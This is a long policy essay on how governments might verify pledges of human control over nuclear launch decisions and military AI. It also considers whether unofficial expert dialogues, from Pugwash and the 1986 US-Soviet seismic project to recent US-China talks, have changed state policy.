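A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state had kept its promise could reduce the danger of inspections. But as Coe and Vaynman point out, both sides would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and had no spies on the team. Nuclear specialists have tried to give part of the inspector's job to a machine instead.

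The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a simple example. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later devised a sensor for a single Soviet factory. The sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without revealing technical details of permitted ones.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a more ambitious system in the Trilateral Initiative, to let the agency monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. A detector would measure radiation from a closed container and send the readings to a computer inside a shielded box, called an information barrier. The computer would check whether the container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Inspectors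 would see only a green or red light. Engineers demonstrated such equipment, but the governments never put it into regular use.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, partly to find out how a country without nuclear weapons could take part. They built a prototype barrier together and rehearsed an inspection in Norway in 2009, using radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

The inspector may fear that the host has rigged the box to show green, while the host may fear that it secretly stores the readings. One remedy is to build several simple, identical boxes. The inspector picks one at random to use and takes the rest apart. If the host supplies ten boxes and has rigged one, the inspector has a 90% chance of taking apart the rigged one. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspector is certain to take apart at least one of them. The host then keeps the box that the inspector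 used, so no stored readings can leave the site. This works only if experts can recognise tampering, which is hard with modern chips.

The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, dealt with distrust of the cameras more simply. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country could inspect the aircraft and its sensors before the flight, or supply an aircraft of its own.

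A barrier for software could check a program's hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Changing anything in the program would almost certainly change the hash. The barrier would compare this hash with that of an approved version and show green if they matched. But a match proves only that the two files are the same, and someone must still establish that the approved version is safe. Inspectors can identify plutonium by its gamma rays because its owner cannot alter their energies, but no measurement can show that a program will never act without an officer. Fujimoto and Benz add that methods for interpreting the inner workings of neural networks are still too immature to produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

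### Six ways to check human control

Governments could combine several methods, some of which need no new technology.

| Method | What it could show about human control | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Describing procedures | Which steps a government says people control | Possible now |
| Observing exercises | That people make the decisions in a rehearsal | Possible now, with little precedent |
| Attesting to code | That a particular machine runs an approved program | Needs more research |
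| Monitoring computing hardware | Very little | Simple checks exist, but most methods need years of work |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Automation that an insider knows about | Needs rules and trust more than technology |
| Intelligence | Contracts, tests or messages that contradict the promise | Already in use |

A description would list each step from a warning to an order and who or what performs it. Even this would take some negotiation, because governments mean different things by a nuclear command system, as Su and colleagues found. In China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems, which is much narrower than the American definition. The two governments could begin with the same generic chart and mark the steps that people control. A dishonest government could draw a false chart, though leaked manuals and contracts might expose it. That risk would be greater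 in the United States, where Congress and the press examine military programmes.

Visitors to an exercise could watch a crew receive a warning, discuss it and enter the codes, much as foreign observers watched troops under the Stockholm rules. In a partial precedent, Russian officers sat with Americans at a base in Colorado around New Year 2000 and watched missile-warning data, because both governments feared that computers would fail when the date changed. The Russians saw only what the Americans chose to share. A host could also have people run the exercise but keep an automatic mode for war. Perimeter was meant for crises, so it would have passed this kind of check on an ordinary day.

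Attestation lets a machine report which software it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how it could work on AI chips. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, then produces a signed report that another processor can verify. According to the paper, the technique needs more research before governments can rely on it, partly because current versions do not cover work spread across several chips.

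That limit would matter less for a warning program small enough to run on one chip. A bigger problem is that the chip's manufacturer could keep copies of the keys and forge reports. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to trust a chip made by the other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-equipped state. Even a perfect report would cover only the sealed machine, so it would not reveal a second machine in the next room or show whether a person or another program had pressed the button marked "approve".

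Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns the thousands of chips that companies use to train and run very large models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two parts. A state declares what its data centres have done, and a verifier checks that the declaration is accurate and that the work followed the rules. The verifier must also make sure that there are no large undeclared computing jobs or hidden data centres. Security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them and sensors that measure power use could supply evidence. The verifier could repeat a sample of the declared work on trusted computers, then add up the computing time to see whether any was unaccounted for.

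These methods are poorly suited to checking a promise of human control. Baker and colleagues deal only with work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they note that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military uses. A warning program running on eight chips would use about 70,000 chip-hours in a year, less than 1% of the 10.8 million that 5,000 chips provide in 90 days, and could fall within the sensors' margin of error. The program might not need special AI chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of hardware checks, does not cover ordinary processors or consumer graphics chips.

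Much of the equipment is also unfinished. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks for evidence of what chips are running in the electric current they draw. Some simpler checks are further along. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established, but classes as novel the idea of asking owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology. That is encouraging for commercial data centres but not for nuclear command posts, whose owners want to refuse such access.

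Whistleblowers could reveal things that no sensor can measure, including how crews behave. Baker and colleagues think programmes to protect whistleblowers are fairly simple and ready to use, but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a secret shared by 200 people has an 87% chance of coming out that year (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), while one shared by five people has about a 5% chance. Building and running another system like Perimeter would probably take hundreds of people, but a handful of engineers could remove an approval step from existing software.

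Nuclear whistleblowers also take serious personal risks. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A government might instead let its officers report to a domestic inspector, but a rival would then have to trust that inspector.

Intelligence agencies can check a rival's promises without its permission. Between the world wars, the naval powers relied on spies and press reports to check limits on battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. To check software, an agency would have to find revealing contracts, recruit engineers or break into networks, and the defenders might mistake a break-in for preparation for an attack. An agency that found a violation might also stay silent to protect its source. Detection depends partly on luck. Coe and Vaynman recall that hidden parts of Iraq's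 weapons programmes came to light only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

Several weak checks could be useful together. Three checks that each had a 30% chance of finding a violation would together have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³), if they failed for unrelated reasons. That would be enough for the easier deal in Coe and Vaynman's model but not for the harder one. In practice, one trick could defeat several checks. A second, secret machine, for example, would not appear in the description, the exercise or the attestation report.

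### Promises that can do without checks

A promise needs little verification when a state would gain little by breaking it. In the worked example from Coe and Vaynman's model, lowering the value of success from 10 to 3 would reduce the necessary chance of detection to zero. States would gain little by breaking some rules for nuclear command, because those rules mainly protect the country that follows them. A government that secretly let one program interpret both its satellite and radar warnings would increase its own risk of a false alarm. It would also gain little by dropping a rule that two people must approve any change to launch software. It might still break such rules to save money or time, but if the rules were published, its own officers could cite them when they objected.

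Governments can also make promises about conduct that the other side will see, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest for technologies in the dead zone. The United States would know whether China had announced a missile test in advance, answered a message on the AI incident channel or stopped an AI agent that had entered an American network. But a state discovers a broken promise only after the harm has begun. That may be acceptable for a late notice or a minor intrusion, but not for a nuclear launch that no person ordered.

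A promise that only people will decide on nuclear use therefore still rests largely on trust. It is worth making anyway, because an honest government gives up almost nothing by making it, and its officers gain a reason to refuse a design that breaks it. But neither side should remove any of its own safeguards because the other has made the same promise.

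## Whether cooperation among experts changes what states do

Scientists and engineers devised most of the checks now proposed for military software, and many also hope to persuade governments to use them. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that arms control diplomats are unprepared for military AI and that AI researchers must take a leading role. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and try to bring them into policy. The best-known examples come from the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists kept meeting while their governments were barely talking.

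### Four possible routes

Experts might persuade a leader that an idea is right. They might work out and test a solution that officials adopt later, or train people who go on to advise ministers and negotiate treaties. Leaders might also decide for reasons of their own and cite the experts to justify the decision.

| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas reach leaders | Records of a leader adopting an argument after hearing it from experts | The leader already held the view, or other pressures pointed the same way |
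| Experts supply a tested solution | A treaty or agency uses their method, instruments or data | Officials had their own method ready |
| Future officials learn from the talks | Former participants join negotiating teams and argue differently from their colleagues | Participants never gain office, or only repeat their government's position |
| Experts provide cover | The decision came before the advice, or leaders cite only experts who agree | A leader changes course at real political cost after hearing the advice |

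An expert proposal that precedes an official agreement did not necessarily influence it. In the second week of September 2026, Jiang Tianjiao proposed an American-Chinese hotline for military AI incidents, and about two weeks later the two governments announced an incident channel. AsiaOne described the dialogue he belongs to as one "whose work helps inform official discussions". But two weeks is very little time for two governments to adopt an idea, and other experts had suggested AI hotlines by 2023. Kelly and colleagues note that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met. Participants in the dialogue may have passed the idea on privately months earlier, but the published dates cannot show whether they did.

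Some apparent successes would happen without any influence from experts. If experts make 50 proposals and governments would have adopted 10% of them anyway, the organisers can list five successes even if no official read the proposals. Comparing similar cases in which experts had different access to officials, or their governments had different interests, is a better test than counting adopted proposals.

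### How arms control ideas reached Moscow

In the early years of the nuclear age, most proposals for dealing with the bomb aimed to abolish it or put it under international control. Around 1960, a group of American economists, physicists and strategists argued instead that the United States and the Soviet Union could remain enemies and still make war less likely by limiting the weapons that gave either side a reason to strike first.

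Missile defences worried the experts most. A country with good defences might hope to destroy most of its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack and intercept the few that survived. The enemy would then build more missiles to be sure that some got through. On this reasoning, each side was safer if it left its own cities undefended against missiles, which many military officers thought absurd.

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces how this theory became policy. A special issue of the journal *Daedalus* set it out in 1960, and an enlarged edition sold 20,000 copies. Several of the theory's supporters advised the Kennedy administration. American scientists then took the argument to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences and in a smaller study group that met for ten years from 1965. At a Pugwash meeting in India in early 1964, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper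 on missile defence and the arms race. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected limits on defences when Lyndon Johnson raised them in June 1967. In 1972, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each only two small defensive sites.

The sequence fits Adler's account, but it also fits other explanations. Soviet military writers were already discussing changes in nuclear doctrine in 1964 and 1965, so they may have been rethinking it independently. Adler himself lists other Soviet motives for signing, including fear of American technology and a desire for recognition as an equal, better relations with the West and savings for the civilian economy. Soviet officials also heard the case against defences directly from the American government, which had made it the basis of its negotiating position.

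A letter from July 1967 is another reason to doubt that exchanges between American and Soviet scientists changed Soviet policy. In it, Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and worked in secret, urged the leadership to accept an American proposal to halt work on missile defences. He did not attend Pugwash meetings. A physicist who understood how cheaply an attacker could overwhelm missile defences could reach the same conclusion without being taught it by Americans, although Sakharov may have read their published work.

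Expert opposition alone did not decide US policy on missile defence. The strategist Herman Kahn, who favoured missile defence, estimated that about 90% of the scientists who usually spoke in public or advised the government on defence opposed it. The Senate nevertheless let Richard Nixon's system go ahead in 1969, by a single vote.

### Pugwash

Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat founded Pugwash, which takes its name from the Canadian village where 22 participants first met in July 1957. Participants were supposed to speak as individuals, without publicity. In *Unarmed forces*, Evangelista (1999) makes the fullest case that these contacts changed Soviet policy. He used Russian archives as well as interviews, so his account does not depend only on participants' later memories.

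Archival evidence can also be exaggerated. One document that Evangelista found particularly valuable is a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. According to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support. He therefore had a strong reason to overstate his influence.

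The clearest early example of an idea moving quickly from experts to governments comes from the negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union regarded such visits as spying. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, which became known as "black boxes". In December, Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three of them on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year.

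Khrushchev believed that two or three inspections would be enough, partly because of conversations between American and Soviet scientists and diplomats, and he felt deceived when the Americans wanted at least seven. The American participants denied offering so few. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal, so nobody needed the black boxes. Informal contacts had passed on a useful technical idea, but also a damaging misunderstanding about what the American government would accept.

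Unofficial experts need some connection to their own governments, or they may have nobody to tell about a new idea, but if they are too close they may only deliver instructions. Evangelista and colleagues describe how American participants at times kept in close touch with the White House so that foreign colleagues would take them seriously. In the early 1960s, the State Department forbade some government advisers to pursue separate talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name. China kept its delegation under political control.

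Evangelista argues that experts' influence in the Soviet system depended on access to the top leader. A scientist with that access might change policy very quickly, because few others could block it, but one without it could do almost nothing. American scientists had many more ways into politics but also many more opponents. The importance of access in the Soviet system helps explain why the same Soviet physicists had much more success after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

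In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Soviet physicists, several of whom were in regular contact with American critics of the plan, argued that their country could defeat the shield with cheap countermeasures and did not need to build its own. Gorbachev at first refused to sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles unless Reagan also limited the shield. He dropped this condition in February 1987, and the two men signed the treaty in December. The scientists had given him a reason to think the concession was safe, though he also badly needed an agreement.

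### The 1986 seismic project

American and Soviet scientists went further on nuclear testing by installing equipment and collecting data together. They hoped to settle a dispute over a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded abroad, using a formula based largely on explosions in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens these waves, while the colder rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan lets them through more easily, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the formula also overestimated a 1965 American test in Alaska, giving 300 kilotons when the announced yield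 was 80. The US government began correcting for the difference in 1977, but by only about half as much as the data suggested.

In May 1986, during a Soviet pause in nuclear testing, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that scientists monitor American and Soviet test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, obtained his government's approval within six days. The NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks, according to *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) by Thomas Cochran, the American physicist who had negotiated the agreement.

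The first station began work at Karkaralinsk on 9 July, and two more followed by the end of August, all about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site. The stations first used portable instruments on the surface. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the permanent equipment planned for each station. Workers drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite, where there is less noise from wind and traffic, for sensors that could record vibrations of up to 100 cycles a second. High-frequency vibrations may reveal explosions that someone has tried to muffle.

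Both governments obstructed the project. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it insisted that the stations shut down around each test. A military official flew in to seal the instruments, and restarting them took so long that they were off about half the time in the first two months. Cochran answered that the project was meant to detect secret tests, so recordings of announced ones were not essential. His group also began to receive advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never announced before.

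The American government would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the planned stations around the Nevada test site unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. The Soviet government refused. The seismologists, whose visas lasted seven days, had to stay in California and choose the sites using slides, maps and rock samples.

In September 1987 the teams set off three large chemical explosions in Kazakhstan. The *Executive Summary* (1988) of a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reproduces a recording of a ten-tonne blast, made 255 kilometres away. The signal is clear even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at the same time. The treaty limit was 15,000 times the size of this blast. But seismologists disagreed about how far results from one quiet region applied to the whole Soviet Union. A government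 trying to cheat could also weaken the waves by exploding a bomb in a large cavity.

Stations inside the country also made it possible to estimate a test's size more accurately, because they could record several kinds of seismic wave. If each of *Z* independent methods is accurate to within a factor of *K*, the combined estimate is accurate to within:

combined factor = *K*^(1/√*Z*)

Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 would together be accurate to within a factor of about 1.5, provided their errors were unrelated. For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would then fall between about 100 and 225 kilotons, instead of between 75 and 300. Critics also thought the government misused the old uncertainty, pointing out that a country testing at 300 kilotons would have had only about one chance in 40 of appearing to stay within the limit.

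### What the governments did with the results

In August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for most nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped and allowed monitoring. It dropped the provision in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. In July 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey take over the work and install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

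The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it. They calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal *Science*, presents the case for the method, which is that distant seismic readings did not measure the size of explosions accurately enough. But CORRTEX works only if engineers know in advance where and when the test will happen, so it cannot detect secret tests. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that officials opposed to a test ban saw this limitation as an advantage.

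In August and September 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. For the American test in Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly gave an embarrassing yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the Soviet news agency said distant seismic stations had measured 140. Both figures are within the methods' margins of error of the limit, so the test may well have been legal.

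Under rules the two governments finished in 1990, each side could measure the other's larger tests with CORRTEX and record them at three seismic stations on the other's territory. The Senate approved the treaty that September. Separately, an American university consortium, the US Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy had set up a joint programme in April 1988, with plans for about 20 stations in the Soviet Union.

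The project's scientists established working contacts and proved that foreigners could run instruments deep inside the Soviet Union. They had much less influence on American policy. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the real obstacle to a test ban was that the US government wanted to keep testing. Christopher Paine worked for NRDC, so he was not a neutral judge, but their explanation fits the White House's refusal of stations that could have provided the data it said it needed.

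Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) go further in their Russian-language history, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, and credit the project with unblocking the official talks. Both have worked at the institute that ran the Soviet side. Their evidence on Soviet politics is more convincing than their evidence for that claim. They report that the defence ministry and the nuclear weapons industry opposed agreements on monitoring, and that Gorbachev saw the project as a way to prove he was serious. They also recall that Soviet censors removed articles about alleged Soviet violations from Western journals, including articles that showed the Soviet Union had complied.

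A later experiment by the same organisers had a different outcome. Hughes, in *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran*, presents the Black Sea experiment as the second verification project that Cochran and Velikhov led. In July 1989 American scientists placed a radiation detector over a missile launcher on a Soviet cruiser and identified the nuclear material in the warhead. They had again shown that a method could work, but this time the powerful US Navy had more to lose from its use and did not want inspectors on its own ships. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons left sea-based cruise missiles to unverified declarations.

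### Gorbachev, money and the military

The publisher's summary of Evangelista's book acknowledges a widespread belief that the scientists had negligible influence on the end of the Cold War and that the Reagan administration deserves sole credit. In *Unarmed Forces*, a review of the book, Abrams (2001) says the idea that Reagan's hard line was vital is part of a "conservative mythology". American pressure and the scientists' advice could both have mattered. The pressure gave Soviet leaders a reason to look for a cheaper policy, and the scientists could tell them which concessions were safe.

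The Soviet economy was in serious trouble by 1986, when falling oil prices cut its export earnings. In a 2001 article, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that economic decline left Soviet leaders with few alternatives to retreat. This is a strong explanation of why Moscow wanted a less expensive rivalry, but it explains less well why Moscow let American seismologists into Kazakhstan, which saved almost no money. Poor countries can also respond to economic strain by relying more on nuclear weapons, as North Korea has.

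Military interests explain the 1974 treaty rather well, because neither military gave up much. Henry Kissinger raised the proposed American limit from 100 to 150 kilotons because the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would not accept less. The limit did not take effect until 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested the larger warheads it wanted for its next generation of missiles. American officials assumed the Soviet Union did the same. But Gorbachev's 19-month pause in testing was a real sacrifice for Soviet weapons designers, whose American counterparts went on testing.

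Gorbachev's rise is the strongest rival explanation, since the scientists needed his approval. But he was not essential for every step, because Leonid Brezhnev's government had accepted a foreign seismic station in principle years before the 1986 project. The Carter administration proposed an American station at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1979, and the Soviet government agreed a few months later. By then Washington had decided that it could not send the equipment because of export controls imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

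The Chernobyl accident in April 1986, a month before Velikhov won approval for the stations, also made Soviet nuclear secrecy harder to defend. Public protest later did more than the seismologists to end testing in Kazakhstan. After two underground explosions leaked radioactive gas in February 1989, a popular movement campaigned to close the site, and the last test there took place that October.

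### China's arms control experts

China had very few arms control specialists in the early 1980s and tended to regard the subject as a superpower trick. Foreign contacts helped to make arms control a profession there. Chinese scientists began regular meetings with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences in 1988, and physicists at the Beijing institute that does calculations for the weapons academy started their own arms control research. An Italian school founded by Pugwash members has also held many seminars in China.

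Li Bin's career is an example of how such contacts can lead to government work. He trained as a physicist in the Chinese weapons complex, spent 1994 to 1996 on a fellowship at MIT and Princeton, and then advised the Chinese delegation at the negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the test ban treaty in September 1996. Its foreign ministry set up a department of arms control in 1997.

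The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued in *Social States* (2008) that contact with international institutions changed Chinese behaviour, partly because officials cared how other countries saw them. His best case is China's decision to sign the test ban after only 45 tests, giving up the chance to catch up with American and Soviet knowledge. But China completed a final series of tests first, and refusing to sign would have left it isolated. Experts helped build the treaties, but the Geneva negotiations also helped build the expert community by creating demand for people who could read seismograms.

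In one modest case, officials took up a task that experts had already tried. In 2008 the American and Chinese scientists published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms in both languages. China later led work on an official glossary for the five recognised nuclear powers, which appeared in 2015.

Talks closer to nuclear strategy produced less. From 2004, the American research institute Pacific Forum and a Chinese foundation ran yearly discussions that officials attended in a private capacity. The discussions ended in 2019 after the American government stopped funding them, and they had not led to regular official talks. Nothing public suggests that the American participants learned in advance about the Chinese missile silo fields that satellite images revealed in 2021. Pacific Forum organised a new unofficial meeting in Shanghai in March 2024. The two governments held arms control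 talks in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

China's foreign ministry now handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, while several American agencies share responsibility for it, according to AsiaOne. A Chinese expert with ideas about AI may therefore find the right official more easily than an American expert would, but that official can also more easily decide what the Chinese expert may say abroad.

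### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the 2024 statement

John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the early meetings of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which began in 2019. In December 2020 they published an account that called on the American and Chinese governments to take up the subject. Some people close to the dialogue credit it with helping to produce the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

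The dialogue could have influenced the statement, since it began five years earlier and dealt with military AI throughout. The former officials who took part were also senior enough to reach people in power. Participants may honestly remember telling officials that an agreement was possible, and those officials may have listened.

But the American government had its own reasons and its own text, the human-control formula it published with Britain and France in 2022. In May 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department publicly asked China and Russia to make a similar promise. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva the same month. China still declined to endorse the broader formula at Seoul in September, then accepted a much narrower one when the presidents met in November. This looks like ordinary bargaining between governments, in which the United States reduced its request until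 China could agree.

No public memo, draft or meeting record shows that either government took the idea or wording of the statement from the dialogue. Supporting evidence could be, for instance, a record that Chinese officials dropped an objection after reading a participant's report. American records of this kind may stay secret for decades, and China might never release its own. The dialogue could still have helped by making the subject familiar in Beijing, but the evidence for that is testimony from people with a stake in the answer. Quite possibly, the statement would have appeared without the dialogue.

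### When technical help makes weapons easier

Cooperation among experts can also have unintended effects. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. In the raw data, countries with at least one agreement started programmes several times as often as those with none.

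A large relative increase in risk can still be small in absolute terms. If help raised a country's chance of starting a weapons programme from one in 2,000 a year to one in 400, the risk would be five times higher, but the country would still be very unlikely to start one in any given year. Only about twenty countries have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so a few doubtful cases can change the statistics considerably.

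India is Fuhrmann's clearest example. Canada supplied it with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for the reactor, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Fuhrmann argues that civil projects train engineers and reduce the cost of a weapons programme, making one more tempting to a government that feels threatened.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested a similar idea on the IAEA's aid in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). The agency's technical cooperation programme pays for equipment, training and advice, much of it for medicine and farming. Using data on projects since the 1970s, they found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and processing of reactor fuel) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. It makes sense that the type of help mattered, because medical projects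 such as cancer clinics do not teach people to handle plutonium.

Critics questioned whether the help caused the weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb may seek reactors and training as a first step, and rich countries with hostile neighbours may want nuclear power and weapons for separate reasons. Matthew Kroenig argued that the danger came from sensitive help, such as bomb designs or enrichment plants, and that ordinary civil cooperation did not have the same effect. Fuhrmann replied that civil aid often came before any decision to build weapons. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. In his view, such programmes attract foreign scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

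None of these studies covers help for a rival that already has nuclear weapons, so they do not show that guarding Russian plutonium or sharing seismic data was a mistake. They do suggest looking closely at which skills a project teaches. The American and Soviet seismologists taught each other to detect explosions, which helped neither side build a better warhead. A joint project on AI reliability could more easily improve a partner's weapons.

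### Who evaluates the dialogues

People who run or fund unofficial dialogues write most of the evaluations of them. Rotblat wrote much of the early history of Pugwash, as Lodovica Clavarino points out in the 2019 review forum. Cochran described the seismic project in a speech accepting a prize for it. In 2020, David Santoro and Robert Gromoll published a review defending the value of the American-Chinese nuclear talks, which Santoro's own institute had organised. Such authors know details that outsiders cannot learn, so their work is worth reading, but they also need funders to believe that the talks were useful.

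In *Talking to the Enemy* (RAND, 2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye studied dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia and separated their effects on participants from their effects on wider debate and on official policy. She found changes in participants' views much more easily than changes in policy. Peter Jones, who has organised talks between Indians and Pakistanis, warns in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015) that success is hard to define and even harder to trace. According to *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on American-Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, many programmes that scientists had supported later faltered.

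Confidentiality makes it difficult to check independently whether expert dialogues change what states do. Participants speak more freely if nobody will quote them, but outsiders then can't find out who proposed an idea first. Organisers also rarely publish reports on dialogues that failed. Funders could learn more if organisers deposited each dialogue's proposals with an independent researcher, who would later compare them with official decisions and interview officials who had never attended. The researcher would also need to count the proposals that governments ignored.

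### How strong the case is for each route

The evidence that cooperation among experts changes what states do is strongest where the experts tested a solution. The 1986 team installed instruments, recorded very small explosions and helped lead to a larger joint network. But governments used such work only when it suited them. The Black Sea experiment was just as successful technically but changed no treaty. For AI, this favours projects that produce something officials could use later, such as a shared test or a glossary.

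There is moderate evidence, including from archives, that experts carried ideas on missile defence and nuclear testing to Soviet leaders. The scientists' influence grew when a receptive leader took power, but Sakharov's letter suggests that some of the ideas would have reached Moscow without them. The evidence that experts influenced the 2024 statement is weak.

Cooperation among experts could plausibly change what states do by training future officials. The best evidence for this comes from China, where former participants advised negotiators, but nobody has measured how differently they behaved from colleagues who never went abroad. Training officials this way is also very slow, so it offers little help with AI systems that change within months.

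Leaders use experts to justify policies they already favor. When seismologists disagreed, the Reagan administration quoted those who doubted Soviet compliance. The seismic project was also politically useful to Gorbachev. But using experts this way can affect what states do, because a leader who wants to overrule his generals may need a respected physicist to say publicly that doing so is safe.
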